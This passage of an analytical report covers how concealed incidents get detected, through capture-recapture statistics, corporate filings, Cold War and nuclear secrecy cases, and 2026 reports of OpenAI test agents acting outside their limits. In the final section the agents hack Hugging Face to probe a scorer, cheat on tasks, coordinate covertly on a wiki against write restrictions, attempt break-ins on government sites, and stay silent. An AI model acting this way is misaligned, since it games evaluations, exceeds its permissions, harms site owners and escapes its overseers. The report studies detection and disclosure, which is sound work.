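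A bigger problem is that some incidents are much easier to find than others. Suppose there are 100 incidents. Twenty involve a death or a lawsuit, and each team has an 80% chance of finding each one. The other 80 are quiet, and each team has only a 5% chance of finding each. On average, each team finds 16 conspicuous incidents and four quiet ones. The teams have about 13 in common, nearly all of them conspicuous (20 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 12.8, plus 80 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.2). The formula then gives 20 × 20 / 13, or about 31. Since the teams already know of 27, they would conclude that they had missed four incidents when they had missed 73.

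Joint concealment can make a capture-recapture estimate too low. An incident that neither team has any chance of finding doesn't affect the estimate, which covers only incidents that at least one search might have found.

The estimate can also be too high. A team that reads court filings and a team that reads nurses' reports will seldom find the same incident, even if there are few to find. The same error occurs when two anonymous records describe one event and nobody notices. Classen and colleagues' figures illustrate the risk, because their three counts add up to exactly 393, which means the methods had no reported overlap and the formula would require dividing by zero. A third independent search helps because researchers can check whether incidents on both of the first two lists are unusually likely to appear on it.

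### What AI companies tell their investors

Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, measured how often publicly known AI incidents also appeared in companies' official filings. They started with 1,389 incidents from 2019 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection that volunteers and editors compile mostly from news reports. They could match 307 of these to 21 companies listed in the United States. For each incident, they searched the annual, quarterly and special reports that the company filed with the US securities regulator in the following 12 months.

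Companies identified the incident in four cases, or 1.3%. In three more, they mentioned a resulting lawsuit or investigation without clearly describing the incident. For 278 incidents, the filings contained only general warnings about the same kind of technology or harm, and just 84 of those warnings matched both. The filings contained nothing relevant to the other 22.

This shows how little an investor who read only these filings would learn about incidents that had been in the news. It doesn't estimate the share of incidents that stay hidden, because all 307 were already public. It also doesn't show that anyone broke the law. Companies must generally tell investors what a reasonable investor would consider important, but no general American rule required them to report AI incidents.

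Chincholikar and Chawla checked their search by reading all the relevant filings for 40 incidents where they had found no disclosure, and again found none. But a sample of 40 can't rule out a miss rate of up to about 7%, which across 300 incidents would mean roughly 20 missed disclosures, three times the seven they found. Disclosure would still be rare, though the exact percentage is less certain than it looks. Four companies (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft) also account for more than three-quarters of the incidents.

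Most of the incidents that did appear in the filings were ones that accountants or lawyers could not leave out. The property company Zillow reported about $304 million in charges from closing a business that bought and sold homes by algorithm, and General Motors reported a $478 million adjustment for its self-driving unit, Cruise. Most of the others involved lawsuits or investigations. None of the 57 errors by generative AI appeared in any substantive way. In most joint concealments, no one sues and the loss is too small to appear in the accounts, so these filings are unlikely to reveal them.

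### Why databases built from news mislead

The AI Incident Database is a partial record. Chincholikar and Chawla could study an incident only if it had attracted news coverage and the coverage named an organisation that they could match to a listed company. The incidents they excluded included 398 in which the database named only individuals or unspecified actors and 243 that involved private companies. Nobody can count the incidents that are missing from the database because they never attracted news coverage.

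News coverage favours events that happen in public. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) studied 962 incidents in the database and found that typical ones ranged from Tesla crashes to deepfake scams. A car crash has witnesses and often a police report, but when hospital software ranks an emergency patient too low, even the patient may see only an ordinary delay. Someone using a news-based database might conclude that self-driving cars cause far more harm than hospital software, when the difference could be mostly in how visible the harm is.

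The database also depends on a handful of submitters, most of them current or former editors, who have contributed hundreds of reports each. In 2025 it held 1,140 incidents, while a mostly automated tracker run by the OECD was adding about 330 reports a month, according to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that editors keep adding incidents from past years, so the latest year's count may rise. Comparing the two collections with capture-recapture can't fix these gaps, because both rely on the press and tend to find the same conspicuous incidents, which would make the estimate of the total too low.

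The editors have tried to fill in the record by inviting developers and deployers to respond to incidents. Richards and colleagues found that only 5.8% of new incidents had received a response since the effort began.

Companies' own disclosures have a different bias, because a developer that investigates carefully and publishes the results will appear in them more often than one that never looks. In *Deviant Machines*, Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) examined 18 documented incidents from 2026 in which AI agents broke rules during training or testing. They describe their record as "selected by disclosure" and don't estimate how often such incidents happen. Estimating frequency also requires knowing how often nothing went wrong, as in a British evaluation that counted unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs.

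### Judging whether a reporting regime works

A rise or fall in reports can reflect a change in the number of incidents, the share reported, or both. Suppose hospitals report 40 software failures in the first year of a new reporting duty and 30 in the second. If there were 100 failures in the first year, the hospitals reported 40% of them. The second year's 30 reports might be 40% of 75 failures, which would mean the software had become safer. They might equally be 25% of 120 failures, which would mean patients were in more danger and hospitals had become more secretive.

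The hospital studies show how an independent measurement helps. In two samples of nearly equal size, the number of injuries that hospitals had captured rose from 40 in 2008 to 94 in 2018. Inspectors' chart reviews found that care had harmed 27% of patients in 2008 and 25% in 2018, so nearly all of the increase came from better recording or from the wider definition of what counted as recorded. Without the chart reviews, a regulator might have thought that hospitals had become more than twice as dangerous.

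A regulator can therefore learn more by repeating several measurements than by watching the number of reports. The first two in this table matter most because together they let the regulator distinguish a change in the amount of harm from a change in how honestly it is reported.

| Measurement | Sign of growing silence |
|---|---|
| Incidents per 10,000 uses, from a random audit of records | Stays level or rises while reports fall |
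| Share of audited incidents that the hospital had already reported | Falls |
| Share of reports that concern near misses | Falls, since near misses are the easiest to hide |
| Time from incident to report | Grows |

Chincholikar and Chawla offer their 1.3% as a baseline for judging later rules, such as the EU's duty to report serious incidents. They found no upward trend in disclosure over the years they studied, so a clear rise after a new rule would be informative, but it would not prove that less was hidden. A company could improve its score by reporting only incidents that the press had already found, so the audit sample should come from records, not the news. Comparing places that adopt a duty with places that don't, as researchers have done with breach notification laws, also helps rule out other causes.

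To reliably detect a rise in the reported share from 40% to 50%, a regulator's audits would need to find about 385 incidents in each of the two years (with a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the rise). Classen and colleagues found 393 injuries in 795 charts because injuries from care are common. If triage software harms one patient in a thousand, the regulator would have to read about 385,000 randomly chosen charts a year. Triggers can cut that number sharply, but the regulator has to use the same ones every year, because a better trigger would look like an increase in harm.

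## Detecting from outside what governments conceal

Regulators can have a legal right to audit hospital charts, but nobody has a similar right to inspect a government that wants to hide something, so other states and independent scientists have had to rely on third-party monitoring. Four cases involving nuclear powers or nuclear material show how well it works. In three, rival governments kept the same secret. In the fourth, no state would admit to an event that instruments across Europe had recorded.

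### Soviet pilots over Korea

On 1 November 1950, in the first months of the Korean War, swept-wing jets surprised United Nations pilots over the Yalu River, on North Korea's border with China. The Soviet Union was not officially fighting, but Russians were flying the jets, according to a 2003 Washington Times review of a history of the air war. The Soviet MiG-15 regiments, each with 35 to 40 aircraft, used Chinese airfields in Manchuria, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Russians in MiG Alley*, and their pilots fought Americans for about two years.

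The American government knew that Soviet pilots were fighting in the Korean War because its radio operators heard them and their ground controllers talking in plain language. In an account that RallyPoint's *Korean War* reproduces, one operator described "fighting our own little war with the Soviets." Moscow had good reason to expect that the Americans would find out, according to Lawfare's review of *Secret Wars* (2018) by the political scientist Austin Carson. Yet neither government ever made the Soviet role public.

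Carson calls this collusion, though he mostly means tacit cooperation, in which each side sees what the other is doing and plays along. In *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015), an article on Korea, he treats secrecy as a way to keep a war limited. ISSF's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* explains that secrecy hides the intervention from hawkish citizens and politicians at home, who might demand a stronger response, and signals to the enemy that the intervention will stay small. If Americans had known that Soviet airmen were shooting down their pilots, they might have demanded attacks on the Manchurian airfields, or on the Soviet Union itself. President Truman would then have had to choose between a much larger war and looking weak.

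This is a clear case of joint concealment, because neither government needed a promise from the other. Nobody asked the families of the dead airmen what they wanted, though they had a strong claim to know who had killed the men.

The secret came out in the early 1990s, about 40 years later, when researchers interviewed former Soviet pilots and gained access to Soviet archives. Declassified American intelligence papers then showed that US officials had known and had worked to keep the secret, according to Arbitter (2020), in *Book Review*. As late as 1983, the US Air Force's official history suggested that the pilots had been Chinese. The radio operators had detected the Soviet pilots during the war, but the public learned nothing from their recordings because the government that owned them wanted silence.

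### The explosion near Kyshtym

On 29 September 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at Mayak, a Soviet plant in the southern Urals that made plutonium for nuclear weapons. The accident, named after the nearby town of Kyshtym, contaminated a strip of land more than 100 kilometres long and forced the authorities to evacuate more than 10,000 people, according to Masson, Steinhauser and colleagues in *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium*. Brown writes in *The Kyshtym Explosion* that the plant's workers lived in a closed city, had signed oaths of secrecy, and enjoyed higher wages and better schools and health care than other Soviet citizens. They therefore risked losing these advantages if they talked.

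The Soviet government stayed silent to protect a weapons programme. The US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had received reports of an accident by 1959 but said nothing in public until 1977, when it released censored papers in response to a freedom-of-information request. Critics of nuclear power have suggested that the CIA wanted to spare the young American nuclear industry bad publicity, but this is an inference. The agency may have had other reasons, such as protecting its sources, and it is unclear how well it understood the scale of the accident.

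Vague reports appeared in the Western press in 1958, according to IChemE, the British chemical engineers' institution, but they led nowhere. In 1976 Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet biologist living in exile in Britain, mentioned the accident in an article for *New Scientist*. Many Western experts didn't believe him, so he looked for proof in the work of Soviet ecologists, who had published studies of plants, animals and water in contaminated areas without explaining where the contamination came from. Understanding Society's *Soviet nuclear disasters* (2019) recounts how Medvedev used incidental details about lakes and streams to work out how far the contamination had spread and roughly what had caused it. Each paper revealed very little on its own, which may be why the censors allowed it to be published.

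American scientists disagreed about his conclusion. In 1979 Stratton and colleagues argued in *Science* that an explosion in a waste tank was "most improbable." A team at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee then reviewed the Soviet literature independently. *Analysis of the 1957-58 Soviet Nuclear Accident* (Trabalka, Eyman and Auerbach, 1979) also drew on the accounts of former Soviet citizens, one of whom had driven in 1961 through a restricted, highly radioactive area 20 to 30 kilometres long. In *Science* in July 1980, the team concluded that a major release had occurred within 50 kilometres of the city of Kasli in the winter of 1957 to 1958 (The Christian Science Monitor, *USSR nuclear accident 'confirmed'*). The area was correct, and the date was only a few months off.

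Even that did not settle the cause. A few years later, *Analysis of the alleged Kyshtym disaster*, a report from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, accepted that the land was contaminated but blamed years of carelessness instead of an accident. The Soviet authorities acknowledged the explosion in 1989, 32 years after it happened and 13 years after Medvedev's article had correctly attributed it to nuclear waste.

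### The Syrian reactor

On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building near Deir ez-Zor in eastern Syria. For more than seven months, Israel, Syria and the United States said little about what the building was. Syria had an obvious motive, because its agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, obliged it to declare any reactor it was building. Israel's motive was closer to the one Carson describes. George W. Bush, the American president at the time, wrote in his memoir *Decision Points* (2010) that the Israeli prime minister wanted secrecy so that Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, would not feel forced to retaliate. Israel did not officially admit the strike until 2018.

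In April 2008 the American government released photographs and other evidence that the bombed building in Syria had been a reactor, and the IAEA received its first information about the site. By then Syria had cleared it. Commercial satellites had taken no sharp pictures of the site in the weeks after the strike. The first one the inspectors could obtain, from 24 October 2007, already showed large-scale clearing and levelling. In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2008; the NPT is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons), the IAEA complained that the bombing and the late information had "severely hampered" its work.

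Inspectors visited in June 2008 and took samples, in which laboratories found a significant number of chemically processed uranium particles. Syria replied that the particles must have come from the Israeli missiles, and pointed out that one sample contained three particles while four others from within 30 metres contained none. The inspectors judged this explanation unlikely because of the particles' shape and distribution. The samples also contained graphite and stainless steel, which are both used in reactors of the suspected type, although the graphite particles were too small to test for purity.

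The plumbing was more revealing. Syria claimed that pumps at the site supplied river water to a civilian treatment plant about five kilometres away. But the IAEA's 2011 report of the same title describes satellite images showing that, before the bombing, the pipes ran from the river to the destroyed building and back, as a reactor's cooling system would. Syria connected them to the treatment plant only after the bombing. The inspectors concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor.

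IAEA inspectors concluded in 2011 that a bombed site in Syria had been a nuclear reactor, but Syria kept denying it and admitted it only after Assad fell in December 2024. On 17 July 2026 the new government wrote to the IAEA about a hidden store, where inspectors had to tear down walls to reach about 73 tonnes of uranium metal (Liechtenstein, 2026, *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*). Most of it was reactor fuel. The inspectors also uncovered the cooling system at the bombed site and confirmed their 2011 finding, and on 9 September the IAEA's board voted unanimously to close the investigation (Liechtenstein, 2026, *UN nuclear watchdog board wraps up probe into Syria’s past secret nuclear*).

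### The ruthenium cloud of 2017

On Monday 2 October 2017, a laboratory in Milan told colleagues abroad that it had found ruthenium-106, a radioactive product of nuclear fission, in the air. It sent the alert through the Ring of Five, an informal network founded in the 1980s by scientists from five countries, which now links laboratories in 22 countries. Many of these laboratories change their air filters on Mondays, and before the day was over the Czech Republic, Austria and Norway had reported ruthenium too. The amounts were harmless but at least 100 times the smallest amount the instruments could detect, and nobody had found this isotope in the global atmosphere since the Chernobyl accident of 1986. Within days, several national authorities had told the public.

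The IAEA asked 43 European states for data and whether they knew of a source. They all sent data, and none admitted to an accident. Authorities in Russia's Chelyabinsk and Sverdlovsk regions ruled out a release there. In November Russia's weather service said it had measured ruthenium in the southern Urals, and the Mayak plant immediately denied being the source. In December Russian officials suggested that a satellite with a radioactive battery had burned up in the atmosphere. The Russian Academy of Sciences convened an international commission, which met twice in 2018 and decided that it lacked the data to reach a conclusion.

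Masson and Steinhauser's team then gathered more than 1,100 measurements of the air and about 200 of material on the ground. They ruled out a reactor accident because it would have released many different radioactive elements, and the filters contained only ruthenium. They also ruled out the devices that doctors use to treat eye tumours. These contain ruthenium alone, but so little that about 25 million of them would have had to melt to match the estimated release of 250 trillion becquerels (a becquerel is one radioactive decay per second).

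On 2 October, the air at Sonnblick, an Austrian mountain station at 3,105 metres, contained about a 29th as much ruthenium as the air in Klagenfurt, in the valleys below. A burning satellite would instead have left more at high altitude than near the ground. Romania had recorded the highest levels, but stations across the country had detected the cloud at the same time, so it must already have been hundreds of kilometres wide when it arrived and have come from far away. When the team traced the winds backwards from one Romanian station, two of the computed paths passed very close to Mayak on 25 and 26 September.

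The filters also showed how long ago the fuel had left its reactor. Some held traces of ruthenium-103, which has a half-life of 39 days, compared with about 372 days for ruthenium-106. The ratio of the two therefore falls at a known rate, and here it indicated an age of 530 to 590 days. The French reprocessing plant at La Hague waits at least four years before handling spent fuel. Mayak had a possible reason to hurry, because it had an order for a very strong radioactive source for a physics experiment in Italy, and making the source required fresh fuel. It cancelled the order shortly after the release. The team treats the link between the order and the release as a hypothesis that its data do not contradict.

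Masson and colleagues (2019) call the Mayak nuclear plant in Russia "a likely candidate" for the source of the 2017 ruthenium release, but acknowledge that the evidence on the ground is weak. A French campaign group took eight soil samples around the plant, none from closer than about 16 kilometres, and only one was abnormal. Russian stations near Mayak recorded some of the highest deposits, but there are also more stations near nuclear plants than elsewhere. In *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release*, Hopp, Zok and colleagues (2020) found that the stable ruthenium isotopes in air filters were consistent with civilian nuclear activity. No state has accepted responsibility.

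### Why some secrets came out sooner

| Case | When outsiders knew | When the public learned | When the responsible state admitted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet pilots in Korea | During the war | Early 1990s, after about 40 years | Early 1990s, through its archives |
| Kyshtym explosion | By 1959 | 1976, after 19 years | 1989, after 32 years |
| Syrian reactor | Before the bombing in 2007 | April 2008, seven months after the bombing | 2026, under a new government |
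| Ruthenium release | 2 October 2017 | Within days | Never |

If Mayak was the source in 2017, the same plant had two large accidents almost exactly 60 years apart. The 1957 accident released roughly 11 times as much ruthenium, along with much other radioactive material, and stayed hidden for 19 years. The world heard about the 2017 release within about a week. Part of the difference was luck, because the heaviest fallout in 1957 landed inside the Soviet Union. But there was also no monitoring network to detect what drifted further. European governments began setting up air monitoring in the early 1960s and expanded it after Chernobyl.

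Laboratories detected the cloud because their instruments were already running. It passed most places in one to three days, so a laboratory that had waited for a reason to start sampling would have missed it. In Syria, nobody willing to publish had a camera over the site during the seven weeks when images would have revealed the most.

The number of independent owners of the evidence is probably the most important difference between the cases. Each additional owner makes disclosure more likely, as does each additional insider who might leak. If each of ten owners independently has a 20% chance of publishing, the chance that at least one does is 89%. Several American agencies may have known about the Soviet pilots, but they answered to one president, so in practice the evidence had a single owner. In 2017, a government that wanted to suppress the news would have had to persuade laboratories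 in more than 20 countries to stay silent.

People who hold the evidence also need somewhere to publish that the concealing parties don't control. Medvedev had a British magazine, and the Oak Ridge team had *Science*. The laboratories that measured ruthenium had national authorities that could speak to the press within two days, and they later had a scientific journal.

Some AI agents act on public websites where strangers can see what they did, but the hospital's triage software leaves traces only in private logs. A designer would have to create an equivalent of the air filters in advance. An ambulance service, an insurer and a registry of deaths might each keep routine records of what happened to emergency patients, with the right to publish any unusual pattern. If they all needed the hospital's permission to publish, the hospital alone would again control disclosure.

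### Detection without an admission

The concealing governments often answered the evidence with another explanation that was easy to offer but took others a long time to test. Russian officials proposed the satellite explanation in December 2017, and it was not fully refuted until July 2019. Testing Syria's story about the missiles meant studying the particles and asking Israel for details of its weapons. Honest doubt can also delay confirmation, as when the Los Alamos report disputed the Kyshtym accident without prompting from Moscow.

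Whether an admission matters depends on the purpose of disclosure. European authorities could tell their citizens that the ruthenium was harmless without knowing who had released it. But outside instruments can show that something happened, and sometimes where, while revealing much less about why. Without an admission, other reprocessing plants could not learn which step had failed, and Mayak's neighbours could not find out whether it might fail again.

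A state can also face consequences without admitting anything. In their 2011 report on Syria, the inspectors noted that it is impossible to prove absolutely whether a state is complying, so the agency must draw "reasonable" inferences from everything available. On that basis, the board found Syria in breach of its obligations the same year (Davenport, 2026, *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA*). Assad still didn't cooperate, but the finding put the violation on record and kept the case open until a government willing to cooperate came to power. No comparable body ruled on the ruthenium release, so a denial was enough to end the matter.

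An authority that investigates AI incidents needs a similar standard. If it has to prove that the triage software caused a death, the developer can block the finding by withholding the logs. If the law lets the authority reach a finding of "very likely" and count missing logs against the party that withheld them, that party gains less by staying silent. The standard should not be so low that a coincidence counts as proof, and a party that discloses its records should have a real chance to clear itself.

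### When silence may keep the peace

Carson makes the most serious argument for leaving a secret alone, which is that publicity can force a government into a conflict it would prefer to avoid. Such secrecy doesn't need to fool the enemy. As War on the Rocks (2019) summarises his view, most attempts don't fool the enemy, and the secret is kept mainly from the public.

The Korean War supports the argument up to a point. Two nuclear powers fought each other in the air for about two years, and the war did not spread. In *Austin Carson*, an E-International Relations interview about his book, Carson argues that limited wars are hard to keep limited and that both adversaries feared escalation enough to hide the same events. His book finds similar behaviour in the Spanish Civil War, Vietnam and the Soviet war in Afghanistan, so the explanation doesn't depend on Korea alone.

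It is hard to show that secrecy kept the peace, because we can't rerun the Korean War with the radio recordings made public. The American and Soviet governments had other strong reasons to avoid a world war, and they might have held back even if their publics had been angry. Evidence that officials feared escalation shows that the fear was sincere, but not that it was correct. The secrecy also kept voters from judging a war in which their country was fighting a nuclear power. Supporters would say that was its purpose, but they are then arguing against letting the public decide, and that argument needs better evidence than the fact that a world war was avoided.

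The argument also holds only for a limited time. The fighting ended in July 1953. One could justify a few more years of silence to protect the radio operators' methods or to avoid inflaming the Cold War, but it is hard to see what danger the Air Force was still preventing in 1983. The wartime precaution had become a habit, and nobody was responsible for ending it. A fixed review date would have forced somebody to justify continued silence. Such dates also help to separate reasons from excuses in ordinary incidents.

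In Syria, silence may have helped to prevent a war in the autumn of 2007, but it also let the government bury the evidence in those same weeks. Telling the IAEA in confidence might have helped, but inspectors can't visit a site without asking for access, and Assad would have learned from the request that others were about to accuse him.

Few AI incidents meet Carson's conditions. A hospital that discloses a software failure may face a lawsuit, but it will not provoke a foreign military response. A government that has traced an attack on its power grid to another state's AI system could argue in good faith that disclosure risks escalation, but it should still have to say when the secrecy will end.

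### Sharing secrets in confidence

Governments also withhold what they know about others because publishing it would reveal how they found out. The target can learn how good a satellite is from a sharp photograph, and which line to stop using from an intercepted call. In *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), Carson and Allison Carnegie, a political scientist at Columbia University, argue that an international body can help if it can receive intelligence, act on it and keep it from spreading. Using data on intelligence given to the IAEA, they found that states shared more after the agency became better at protecting secrets, and that the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell.

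A body that can keep secrets can therefore learn things that a fully open one would not. It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from stronger protection, because the agency's powers and world politics changed at the same time. The general idea is still plausible, and it applies to companies too. A developer might show a regulator how it detected misuse of its model if it were confident that the people misusing the model would not learn the method.

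This means the public has to trust conclusions it can't check. The IAEA's assessment of the Syrian site just after the bombing relied on satellite pictures from member states, and the agency could show them even to Syria, the accused party, only as far as the providers allowed. Its 2008 report was for official use only until the board released it in June 2011. Its September 2026 report was also confidential, and the public learned what it contained because journalists saw copies. Carnegie and Carson add that the arrangement gives influence to the states with the best intelligence, since they can choose which violations the inspectors hear about. The states that knew about the reactor in 2007 told the agency only after one of them had bombed it.

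The ruthenium measurements came from both a treaty organization and an informal European network. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization monitors for secret nuclear tests, and some of its stations around the world detected traces as far away as Florida, Kuwait and Mongolia. Researchers who want its data must sign a confidentiality agreement and may not pass on the raw measurements. The European network had a smaller reach, but its scientists published their readings, so anyone can check the calculation that traced the cloud to the Urals.

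## Finding undisclosed activity by AI agents

The laboratories that detected the ruthenium cloud were already sampling the air when it arrived. Similarly, in 2026, some old websites and public archives happened to have records of what AI agents had done on them. An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out long tasks on its own, such as searching the web or writing and running code. OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, was both the developer and the deployer of most of the agents that outsiders could identify, so there was no separate customer who might have disclosed the activity.

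### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where researchers and companies share AI models and data. On 16 July 2026 it announced that an AI agent had broken into the computers that run its live service. The company didn't know whose agent it was. Coverage in the trade press continued on 20 July with Underhill's (2026) *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible and that it had been testing their hacking skills, according to PYMNTS's *Independent Investigators Uncover Broader Rogue Activity by OpenAI Agents*.

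On 8 July OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test, each meant to work alone. Many of the tasks were impossible, and agents given one tended to look for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The attack's main aim seems to have been to learn how the automated scorer worked.

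According to a timeline in collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, a security alert at OpenAI flagged unusual network activity on 27 June, and staff traced it to tests and decided not to stop them. OpenAI copied the agents' message board for investigators on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face's announcement.

Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether it would have come forward if Hugging Face had stayed silent. When a victim goes public and looks for the culprit, exposure becomes more likely, so the culprit has less to gain from silence. But OpenAI might have come forward just as quickly without that pressure.

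Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that none of the agents told anyone at OpenAI about the activity and only a handful considered it. Insiders who share a boss or a lawyer tend to stay quiet together, and the same may be true of agents that share a model, as about 95% of these did. A company can't count on its agents to report such activity, however many of them are involved.

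### The German wiki

In late August, Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and a few colleagues searched the internet for signs of unauthorised agents and found about 18,000 posts. Most were on DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers that people had edited only about 20 times in the previous decade. OpenAI had apparently given the agents timed research questions and allowed them to read the web but not to write on it. The agents wrote on the wiki anyway, sharing answers and discussing how to get round their restrictions.

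A moderator began deleting the pages in June, but the wiki keeps a copy of nearly every edit, so the researchers could reconstruct the pages. The researchers dated the first post to 24 May. Internet addresses linked to OpenAI first visited the wiki on 21 June, and the agents almost stopped posting the next day. On 26 June, 33 such addresses visited. The researchers concluded that OpenAI had discovered the message board and probably shut the agents down.

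The public learned of it on 4 September from Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026), 103 days after the first post and 75 days after the first visit from OpenAI. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and had kept quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face attack. Four people said that some investigators had wanted to examine the agents' activity more widely, but that others in the company, including legal advisers, had resisted. Outsiders found the posts, but the wiki could not have revealed what happened inside the company, so that information had to come from insiders.

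OpenAI's spokesperson said that the company could not respond properly to findings that Reuters and the researchers had refused to show it. The spokesperson denied that the company's lawyers had discouraged investigation, and said that the wiki activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and so would not have belonged in a report on that attack. OpenAI also said that it had disclosed relevant incidents and had acted in good faith by working with outside experts.

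OpenAI later confirmed the wiki incident in a public statement, according to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*. The company described the incident as misalignment, meaning that an AI system failed to follow human intentions, and compared it to cases it had already disclosed. It argued that the industry had no standard for disclosing such events and promised to publish a framework. It didn't say when it had learned about the wiki, although the European Commission confirmed receiving a report from the company.

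The researchers also think the wiki agents were probably separate from the ones that attacked Hugging Face. That would explain why a report on Hugging Face left the wiki out, but not why OpenAI didn't publish a separate one. Outsiders can't settle the dispute about the lawyers, because anonymous witnesses make the claim and the company denies it. After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them says it refused to answer.

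Satter and Seetharaman's *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* reports that Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer who hosts the wiki, said OpenAI had never been in touch. The moderator had probably taken the posts for spam. Only one side was concealing the activity, but the people who ran the wiki didn't know enough to complain, so it went undisclosed for more than three months, just as if both sides had hidden it.

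### The searches that followed

Von Arx's group published its data, and other people started using it within hours. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the data to his AI agent and told it to look elsewhere for the same odd names and repeated phrases. He belonged to Swarmchasers, a volunteer group that soon traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*. Most of these sites held only a handful of posts, and much of the evidence had no independent confirmation.

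By 9 September, Reuters had reviewed the work of six investigators or groups, who looked for identical text, similar usernames and attempts to answer the same obscure questions, such as how common cancer is in Iowa. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a California nonprofit, counted 18 new sites with activity between May and July, and Von Arx's group counted 23. The sites included a chemistry wiki that a high-school teacher had set up in 2008 and the personal websites of two Polish technology workers. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes how Kenneth DeGraff, a software developer, found that a public statistics page at Vanderbilt University had logged tens of thousands of visits by agents, along with their queries about FBI crime figures.

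Reuters could not verify every site, but all the investigators it spoke to put the number above 10. Von Arx warned that every count was incomplete: "We have no idea how much is out there." OpenAI has since sent notices to more than 100 organisations, so the early counts were probably much too low.

Agreement between these searches is weak evidence that they found nearly everything. Many investigators started from the text on the German wiki, so they would tend to miss the same agents, and a capture-recapture estimate of the total based on their lists would be too low.

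Transluce, an AI research organisation, found more activity in a different kind of record, the public reports on urlquery.net. The site opens web addresses for people who want to check whether they are safe, and agents had been using it to reach other sites. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) released tens of thousands of these records on 23 September in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*. The records move the earliest known activity from May to 6 March, with weaker signs from November 2025, and show similar activity as late as 16 September.

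The records also showed that in May and June, agents had tried to break into three providers of public data: the University of New Mexico's digital library, the statistics website Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The agents were working on ordinary research questions and turned to hacking when other methods failed. None of the attempts seems to have succeeded, although Cable and colleagues could not see private scans on the same service. On the day they published, the Australian prime minister announced that OpenAI's agents had got into several government websites, including a Medicare portal, and OpenAI acknowledged its involvement.

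A week later, Cable and colleagues' *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (2026) added records from Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive that saves pages on request. On 17 June, agents had used it to send more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website, including one crude, unsuccessful hacking attempt. The archive had also captured 899 requests to Library and Archives Canada, apparently for divorce records from 1905 to 1911, 13 of them attempted attacks. The department said it had seen no effect on its services. Canada said nothing indicated a breach, according to Reuters' *AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website, research firm says* (2026).

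Asymmetric Security, a company that investigates cyberattacks, then spent 48 hours examining the public data. *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents had reached test versions of several websites, which owners use to try out changes before publishing them. As far as the company knows, all the data on those test sites was already public. But some records of the agents' activity had disappeared or were inaccessible, so the company could not rule out that agents had seen something sensitive.

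### Whose agents were they?

Finding traces of agents is easier than proving who ran them. About half of the agents on the German wiki used names that suggested a link to OpenAI, but anyone can sign a post that way. ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* reports that about 98.5% of their edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses, but so do many other companies. The visits from OpenAI's addresses are better evidence, because the agents nearly stopped posting a day later and an impostor could hardly have arranged that. OpenAI's confirmation then removed the remaining doubt.

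Several later findings depend on that confirmation. Cable and colleagues linked the attempts on the Australian institute and Data USA to the wiki agents because the targets, methods and timing matched. They did not directly link the University of New Mexico case in the same way. At the Department of Education, more than 10,000 requests carried a tag beginning with "oai", and nearly all of these fitted one question from Google's public test of web-search skills. The tag is evidence of a link to OpenAI, but anyone can run Google's test and add such a tag. In the Canadian case, Cable and colleagues declined to name OpenAI with confidence, although the methods were similar.

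In most other cases the evidence is weaker. The Swarmchasers could not trace most of their sites to any company. In October, Transluce's *Incident Investigations* listed a volunteer's report on agents that had searched five newspaper archives and whose model and operator were unknown. Another volunteer found that models from other developers, including MiniMax M3, GLM 5 and Grok 4.5, had tried to get round website restrictions during public tests. A model's name identifies only its developer, and someone else may have been running it.

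A false accusation could do lasting damage to the accused company and to the searchers' credibility. Transluce labels its evidence as higher or moderate confidence, so readers can distinguish a confirmed case from a resemblance. A developer can usually find out quickly whether its agents were responsible by checking its own logs, but it has little reason to do so when the evidence against it is weak. As with the ruthenium release, outsiders may be able to identify only a likely source.

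### Investigation by invitation

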